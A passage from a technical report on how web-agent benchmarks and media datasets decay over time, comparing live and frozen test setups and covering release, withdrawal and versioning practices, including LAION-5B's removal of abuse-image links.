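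*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measures decay in online tools that agents call directly, without a browser. It replayed 246 recorded runs and sorted the calls into those that returned the same result, those that returned a different result, and those that failed because the interface or the data had changed. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. Telling temporary outages from permanent losses would have required retries spread over hours.

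*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) lists 23 addresses and 20 tasks that depend on website content, and promises to check them by hand at intervals. It also logs every change as a new version and archives the old ones, so others can still inspect the test behind an earlier score.

### Copies of whole websites

The alternative is to take the test off the live web. *WebArena* (2023) did this for tasks on websites, because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes made it hard to compare systems over time. The method has four steps:

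1. Install open-source software of the kind that real shops, forums and similar sites run on.
2. Fill it with data from the real sites.
3. Package each site so that every run can start from the same saved state.
4. After the run, have a program check the agent's answer or the state of the site, for example whether the order is in the shop's database.

An agent can place an order or delete an account on a copy of a website without consequences, whereas live benchmarks mostly avoid such tasks. Of *WebHarbor*'s 3,518 tasks, 1,117 require the agent to log in and 1,253 change something on the site.

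The main drawback is the work of building the sites, so WebArena covers only six. Its copy of Wikipedia alone is 89 GB, according to Ishmam and Marino. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a successor from November, has 20 applications and starts each task from its own prepared data.

*WebHarbor* could include 153 sites because AI agents did most of the programming. An agent explores the real site and builds a copy with only the pages and functions that the tasks need. It then attempts the tasks on the copy, adds whatever is missing and tries again. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 copies still had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match the descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. People therefore reviewed every site in two or three rounds of one to two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours in total. The whole project took 57 people about five months. *WebAnything* (2026) tries to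 avoid manual work on individual sites, but warns that a program checking its own copy can miss differences from the original.

Freezing a site also preserves any mistakes in the tasks. WebArena needed a later release, WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as having audited tasks and reference answers, more reliable scoring programs and numbered versions of the data.

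### A fixed collection for search questions

For search questions, a team can replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp comes without the pages that support its answers, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, had to find them:

1. They gave each of the 1,266 questions, with its answer, to OpenAI's o3 model and had it search for pages that supported every clue. This failed for 124 questions.
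2. They downloaded the pages and dropped another 137 questions because at least one page was unobtainable.
3. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer the remaining 1,005 questions, and looked for better ones where they weren't. 830 questions passed.
4. To make the search difficult, the team split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the results as distractors.

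The collection has 100,195 documents, and every agent searches the same ones, so researchers can measure the effect of the agent separately from that of its search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a search tool that compares meanings. On the live web, a commercial search engine can change without notice, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference between an old score and a new one comes from that change.

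BrowseComp-Plus dropped a third of BrowseComp's questions, and those whose evidence is hard to find or download were probably more likely to be dropped. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

The small collection may also make the search easier, as a small gallery does in a retrieval test. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding 9.7 million documents. They describe the larger collection as roughly 10 times the original size, but it is almost 100 times. With meaning-based search, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With keyword search it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of which words are rare. Meaning-based search remained more accurate, but the experiment covered only two weak models. *CORE* (2026) uses a much harder version of the test, which pairs the BrowseComp-Plus questions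 with an independent collection of 553 million documents.

As with websites, freezing a collection of documents doesn't correct wrong answers. *FineVerify* (2026) confirmed 10 errors in a sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, including questions with more than one valid answer. Reviewers checked only the questions that the method flagged, so the sample may contain more errors.

### What a frozen web no longer tests

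An agent that does well on a copy of a website may still fail on the real site. Copies usually lack cookie banners, bot detection, sudden outages and redesigns. A fixed document collection can't test whether an agent finds today's price or notices that a page is out of date. Because the questions in a frozen test stay the same for years, they may also end up in the training data of new models.

Few studies directly compare the same agents on the live web and a frozen copy of it. The closest is *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), which gave research agents a search tool covering two frozen crawls of the web. The agents' reports scored about as well as those written with commercial live search. But the questions were broad, so many pages could contribute to a good report, and the reference documents came from one of the two crawls. The result may not hold for BrowseComp-style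 questions, which often depend on one obscure page.

The evidence for browsing is more indirect. *WebHarbor* reports that a small agent trained on its copies of websites was competitive with leading open-source agents on live ones, so the copies must preserve much of what matters.

Rankings of search systems also tend to stay similar as a collection ages. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared search models on two snapshots of technical documents, from October 2024 and October 2025. All but one of the questions still had an answer, though often in a different project's files, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was as high as 0.978. The team judged the documents again for the new snapshot, which a group simply rerunning an old test would not do. In *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), results for web search in March and August 2023 had a correlation of 0.965,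 but a comparison for scientific search gave a tau of only 0.587.

### What to record for a live run

Nobody can repeat a live run exactly, so the records have to show what the agent faced. *RMSWeb* ran all its models within the same time window because live scores drift, and any comparison with an older system needs the same. This can be expensive. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one run of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks cost between $171 and $1,610, depending on the model and the software around it. A paper on a live benchmark should include:

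- The dates of the run and of the judging, the country, the browser, and any proxy or VPN.
- The version of the task list and the exact text of each task after any change of dates.
- A screenshot of every step and a saved copy of each page that the agent used as evidence.
- For search, the items that *VistaHop* (2026) records: the provider, the time, the queries, the ranked results and whether the tool reused stored results. Any blocked addresses belong here too.
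- The rules for CAPTCHAs, outages, retries and human help. Akkil and colleagues allow a retry only when the cause lies outside the agent.
- Every task the team changed or excluded, with the reason, and the score with the excluded tasks counted as failures.

The log of changed and excluded tasks can be short. This one uses tasks from WebVoyager, and its decisions follow Akkil and colleagues:

| Task | Problem | Decision |
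|---|---|---|
| Hotel in Bali, 1 to 4 January 2024 | The dates have passed | Ask for 20 to 24 days after the run |
| Locksmiths in Texas City that are open now | The answer depends on the hour | Ask for those open at 10 a.m. |
| World record for the men's 100 metres | Many models know it without the web | Exclude |
| Chocolate chip cookie recipe with five stars | Hard to find, but possible | Keep unchanged |

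## Releasing a dataset that lasts, and the case for letting items disappear

When a dataset's makers publish only URLs, every user has to count missing items, check downloads and rescore old systems. A team can spare its users much of this work by planning for it before release. The options differ in cost, in how long they last, and in how well they handle removal requests.

### Files that anyone may copy

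The safest option is to collect only items that a team may legally redistribute, and to publish the files themselves. *FSD50K* (Fonseca, Favory and colleagues, 2020) did this with 51,197 sound clips from Freesound, whose recordings all have Creative Commons licences. People labelled the clips with 200 of AudioSet's categories, and the audio is on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. The FSD50K team built the dataset partly because AudioSet was shrinking. On 11 May 2020, they could download only 18,205 of AudioSet's 20,371 evaluation clips, a loss of 10.6%.

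FSD50K has about a fortieth as many clips as AudioSet. Fonseca and colleagues accepted the smaller size because training sounds are plentiful on the web, whereas large, carefully labelled test sets are rare. For the same reason, a team that can't host everything could host only the test split. At Kinetics-600's average clip size of about 1.6 MB, 20,000 test clips would take up only about 32 GB.

An open dataset can be large. AViD, the video dataset by Piergiovanni and Ryoo, has about 450,000 clips, roughly as many as Kinetics-600, showing 887 actions and taken from Flickr, Instagram and other sites. The clips' Creative Commons licences allowed the team to alter the videos as well as distribute them, so the team blurred every face. AViD therefore leaves out actions that depend on the face, such as smiling or putting on make-up.

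An open licence settles only the copyright. A photographer can license a picture, but the people in it may never have agreed to anything. Some Creative Commons licences also require users to credit the author or share derived works on the same terms, and it is unresolved whether a trained model's output can meet those conditions. *Public Domain 12M* avoids them by using only images marked as public domain or CC0, a waiver of all copyright. This skews the collection towards Western and older pictures, so it is a poor test of whether a model recognises the things people own today.

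### Replacing withdrawn images

The maintainers of Public Domain 12M keep the images on their own servers and swap out any that have to go. Anyone can flag an image and give a reason, and the flagged image disappears from public view at once. After a review, the maintainers either restore it or choose a substitute from their reserve. They look for a close match in:

- what the picture shows and how it looks, which they measure by comparing embeddings
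- its score from a model that predicts how attractive people find an image
- its dimensions and file size
- how complete its metadata is

Every item has its own changelog, which the maintainers can condense into notes for each new version.

This works well for training data, where the aim is to keep the size and mix of images steady. It is riskier for a test set, because none of these criteria measures how difficult an image is. If the maintainers replaced 100 of 10,000 test images, a model's score could move by up to one percentage point. A close match may also share the original's fault, for instance if it shows the same person on the same day, so somebody has to look at each replacement.

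The makers also waited two weeks after listing new images from Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist before downloading them, which gave the sites' moderators time to remove unsuitable pictures. A team that publishes only addresses could use a similar delay, since the tweet counts show that people delete many posts within days.

### Sources that stay online

A team that can't redistribute its items can at least choose them from a source where they are likely to stay online. *HAPACT* is a benchmark in which models have to find the moment when a person in a film is struck, and the part of the body affected. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) took its 2,884 clips from Movieclips, an official YouTube channel with scenes from films. They cite Bain and colleagues, who found that only 0.3% of the channel's videos disappeared between 1 January and 1 September 2020. That is less than 0.5%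 a year, compared with roughly 2% to 4% for the Kinetics datasets.

However, the count is six years old, and a low rate in the past is little assurance when every clip depends on one account. If the owner closed the channel or made it private, all the clips would disappear on the same day. Using a single channel also restricts the content, here to staged violence and accidents.

HAPACT is also unusually sensitive to content drift. It provides video identifiers, times and labels but not the footage, and the average impact lasts 4.8 frames, or a fifth of a second. If the channel's owner trimmed a quarter of a second from the start of a video, a typical label would no longer overlap with the impact it marks. The video would still count as available, so a retention check wouldn't reveal the problem.

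### Features, item lists and page addresses

Dataset makers who can't share sounds or images can share numerical features computed from them, as Google did with AudioSet. These features don't decay, but they limit the methods researchers can use, so many groups download the videos anyway and end up with different data from one another.

The easiest measure is to publish a list of the items used, as the CAV-MAE team did. Other groups can then work out which of those items they also have, though the list can't restore deleted videos.

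An address list is more useful if it also gives the address of the page where each image appeared. CommonPool gives only the address of the image file. Lee and colleagues found that about 46% of the images on its 50 largest domains come from content delivery networks or web-hosting companies, which store files for other people's websites. Without the page address, users can't tell which website such an image came from or whether the site's terms allow copying. The page address would also help a group trying to recover a lost image, since the site may have moved the file without deleting it.

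### A service that holds the data

Dataset makers can also keep the data and let others query it. TREC's organisers did this with Tweets2013, after two years of having participants download the tweets themselves. Participants' programs sent queries to a search interface and got back matching tweets, with details such as posting time and retweet count.

All the participants therefore searched the same collection, and the organisers could remove deleted tweets in one place. But participants could do little more than reorder the tweets the organisers' search engine returned, so a group with a new way of searching the whole collection couldn't test it.

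Sequiera and Lin see long-term upkeep as the biggest difficulty with the tweet interface. Somebody has to run the service, manage access and fix faults for as long as researchers use the collection. Researchers in 2017 were still using TREC collections from the 1990s, and Sequiera and Lin found it hard to imagine anyone supporting the interface for two decades.

They found a replacement in the Internet Archive, which had recorded the same public sample of Twitter and offered it for download. Its copy contains 94.7% of the tweets the organisers collected. This was lucky, because the Archive had not made its recording for TREC. A team planning such a service should decide at the start who will take over the data when the funding ends.

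### Refilling a dataset that has shrunk

Makers can also repair a dataset by adding new items. For the 2020 edition of Kinetics-700, Smaira and colleagues added clips to the 123 actions that had fewer than 700. They searched YouTube in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, with more synonyms and verb forms than before. They kept 38% of the candidate clips for "stacking dice" but only 2%, or about one in 50, for "twiddling fingers".

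The refilled dataset is a new benchmark. An I3D network scored 59.3% on the new edition's validation split and 58.2% on its test split, compared with 58.0% and 57.6% for Kinetics-700. It is unclear from the paper whether the team tested the Kinetics-700 model on the old or the new held-out clips.

New validation clips can explain only a little of the 1.3-point gap. The new validation split has 34,256 clips, and 34,056 of the old ones were still available. If the team kept all of those and added 200, a model that got every new clip right would gain 0.25 points. The extra training clips matter more. The training split gained at least 13,423 new clips, or about 109 for each of the 123 actions. On the steepest part of the I3D curve above 400 clips per action, 100 more clips per action raised accuracy by 2.4 points. At that rate, accuracy on the 123 actions would improve by about 2.6 points and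 the overall score by a little under half a point. Much of the rest may be random variation in a single training run.

Whatever the exact mixture, the same network scored 1.3 points higher on the new edition, as large a gain as many papers claim for a new method. A score from a Kinetics-700 paper therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one from the 2020 edition. Smaira and colleagues made the editions easy to tell apart by putting the year in the name. A team that refills a dataset can also keep scores more comparable by adding new items only to the training split and letting the test split shrink.

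The old edition of a dataset usually stays in use alongside the new one. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections of small images. Up to 10% of their test images have duplicates in the training split, so researchers built a corrected version, ciFAIR, that replaces the duplicates with new images. Many groups continued to use the original.

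### When somebody wants the item gone

People often remove items for good reason, though this report has so far treated missing items as damage to the dataset. They delete posts that they regret, that attract harassment, or that reveal where they live. A researcher who keeps a permanent copy overrides that decision, usually without the poster's knowledge.

Some platforms also require researchers to delete data they have collected. Sequiera and Lin quote the Twitter agreement of the time, which required developers to "delete content that Twitter reports as deleted or expired". Twitter sent these reports in the same stream as new tweets, so anyone who stored tweets had to monitor the stream indefinitely.

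Sequiera and Lin identified deleted tweets using deletion notices from April 2013 to the end of 2016, which two separate programs recorded because each sometimes failed. In 2016 alone, about three years after the tweets appeared, users deleted 7.5 million of them, or 3.4% of those left. A group that stopped checking after the first year would have kept millions of tweets it was supposed to delete.

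How much deletions harm research depends on the subject. Deletions barely affected Sequiera and Lin's search scores, but missing tweets almost erased the effect for women politicians in Küpfer's reproduction of the study of violent tweets. Deletion rules usually treat the people who posted those tweets the same as somebody who deletes a photograph of their child, though they had a much weaker claim to have their posts forgotten.

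### Private data and consent in CommonPool

The strongest evidence that some items should disappear comes from CommonPool. Hong and colleagues found credit cards and passports among its images and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. CommonPool's download program blurs faces to protect privacy, but they estimate that it misses at least 100 million real faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the dataset gives the position of every detected face, which makes the faces easier to extract.

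Unlike hosted files, an address list seems well suited to withdrawal, because once an owner takes an image off the web, later downloads won't include it. But the owner has to know that the image is in the dataset and have control of the website. Deleting the image also doesn't remove existing copies, and people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, 2.2 million times by the time of the study. In one case that Hong and colleagues cite, a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B. One of its makers replied that the website was responsible, since the makers "are not hosting any of these images".

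Many website owners object to copying without taking anything down. Lee and colleagues studied the 50 largest domains in the English part of CommonPool's small pool:

- About 60% of the images come from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.
- For 353,324 images, the site's robots.txt file mentions the crawler of Common Crawl, the web archive from which the makers took their addresses. In 89% of these cases it bans the crawler from the whole site.

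Common Crawl obeys such bans, so the owners probably added them after the archive had collected their pages. Anyone who downloads CommonPool today still requests the images, but under a different program name. A withdrawal therefore takes effect through link rot only when the owner removes the file.

Lee and colleagues want dataset makers either to warn users that they are responsible for respecting these restrictions or to release files whose owners have agreed. They favour asking permission first over letting people opt out later. The difference can be large. In October 2024, the makers of Public Domain 12M checked its addresses against a registry of people who object to AI training and found no matches, whereas Hugging Face had found 25.4% of the addresses in CC3M on it.

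The law varies by place. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data even if it is public, and gives people a right to have it deleted, with some allowances for research. California's law exempts much public information and applies mainly to large businesses, so a university that compiles a dataset may not have to follow it. A dataset maker with users in many countries can't rely on the most lenient of these laws.

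### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse among the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B. The observatory and its partners passed the links to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2023). LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added in its notice that such material must be deleted immediately under the GDPR.

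The LAION-5B case is a strong argument against permanent snapshots. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, concluded that anyone who had downloaded the dataset's images, even as late as 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. LAION disputes the number. It later matched 2,236 links and estimates that more than half were already dead. But a group with an old copy may still have images that have since gone offline, and a more complete copy is likely to contain more of them.

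LAION spent eight months cleaning the list and announced the new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Two child protection organisations provided 16.2 million checksums of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION had computed checksums for its own images in early 2023 to keep the dataset unchanged and protect it from data poisoning. By comparing the two sets, it could find and remove matches without anyone having to open a link.

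Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions. For the "research" version, LAION also removed entries that its filters rated as very likely to be unsafe, about 65 million in total. For "research-safe", it removed about 176 million, including most pornography. Neither version adds links, so both are subsets of the original.

A group that still has the old dataset can compare it with the new list and delete everything missing from the new one. LAION says this comparison is safe to publish because the few illegal links are mixed in with tens of millions of harmless ones. A list of only the illegal links would have helped people find the material.

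The new total is 5,526,641,167 pairs, more than 320 million below the original, a drop well above what either filter removed. An unexplained gap like that hardly matters for training an image model, but in a test set it would make a change in scores impossible to explain. A removal notice should account for every missing item, if only by category.

### Old copies of withdrawn datasets

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't stop people from using it. Luccioni and colleagues traced what happened to six datasets after their makers withdrew them or cut them down. In 2019 Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces that included many private people, saying that the "research challenge is over" and not mentioning the privacy complaints. Within two months somebody had uploaded it to a torrent site, and researchers have since used it in hundreds of papers. Tiny Images was the only one of the six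 whose makers asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

Luccioni and colleagues propose three remedies: a public report on why and when a dataset was withdrawn, a permanent identifier for each dataset, and a central directory that researchers and reviewers can check. These would help people who want to follow the rules, but they can't remove copies shared by torrent.

### A test set that people can leave

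A dataset can't fully guarantee both a fixed test set and a right to withdraw items, because any item may have to be removed. But a test set can lose items in a controlled way, so that scores remain comparable.

The maintainers remove items in batches, for example once a year, and give each batch a new version number, but they have to remove harmful material at once. They don't replace removed test items, so each version is a subset of the one before, as Re-LAION-5B is of LAION-5B. The items shared by any two versions are therefore those in the newer one.

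They also keep each baseline's answer for every item. After a removal they can delete the rows for the withdrawn items and recalculate the scores, without running any model. This invented example starts from 20,000 clips:

| Version | Clips left | Withdrawn since the last version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20,000 | – | 75.00% | 74.00% |
| 1.1 | 19,960 | 40 | 75.02% | 74.01% |
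| 1.2 | 19,800 | 160 | 75.17% | 74.08% |

A new model that scores 75.1% on version 1.2 is slightly behind model A, as the last row shows. Without that row, the new model's makers would probably have compared their score with model A's original 75.00% and reported an improvement.

If the withdrawn items come from the training split, recalculating isn't enough, because the baselines have already learned from them. The maintainers would have to retrain the baselines for each version, and as with the TREC interface, somebody has to keep paying for that. The maintainers could retrain one cheap baseline every time and the others only when its score has clearly changed.

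Publishing the removals can itself do harm. If version 1.1 lacks 40 clips, anyone with version 1.0 can see which 40 people asked to leave. Removing clips in larger batches hides these people better. So does removing some clips that nobody asked to withdraw, though this shrinks the test set. The public notice can give the number of withdrawn clips per class, without identifiers, so that researchers can check for selective loss.

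The maintainers still have to reach the people who already have a copy. LAION now asks for a name and affiliation before anyone can download Re-LAION-5B. Such a register would let maintainers write to everyone on it when a new version comes out. It also makes the dataset less open, and it doesn't cover people who got their copy from somebody else.
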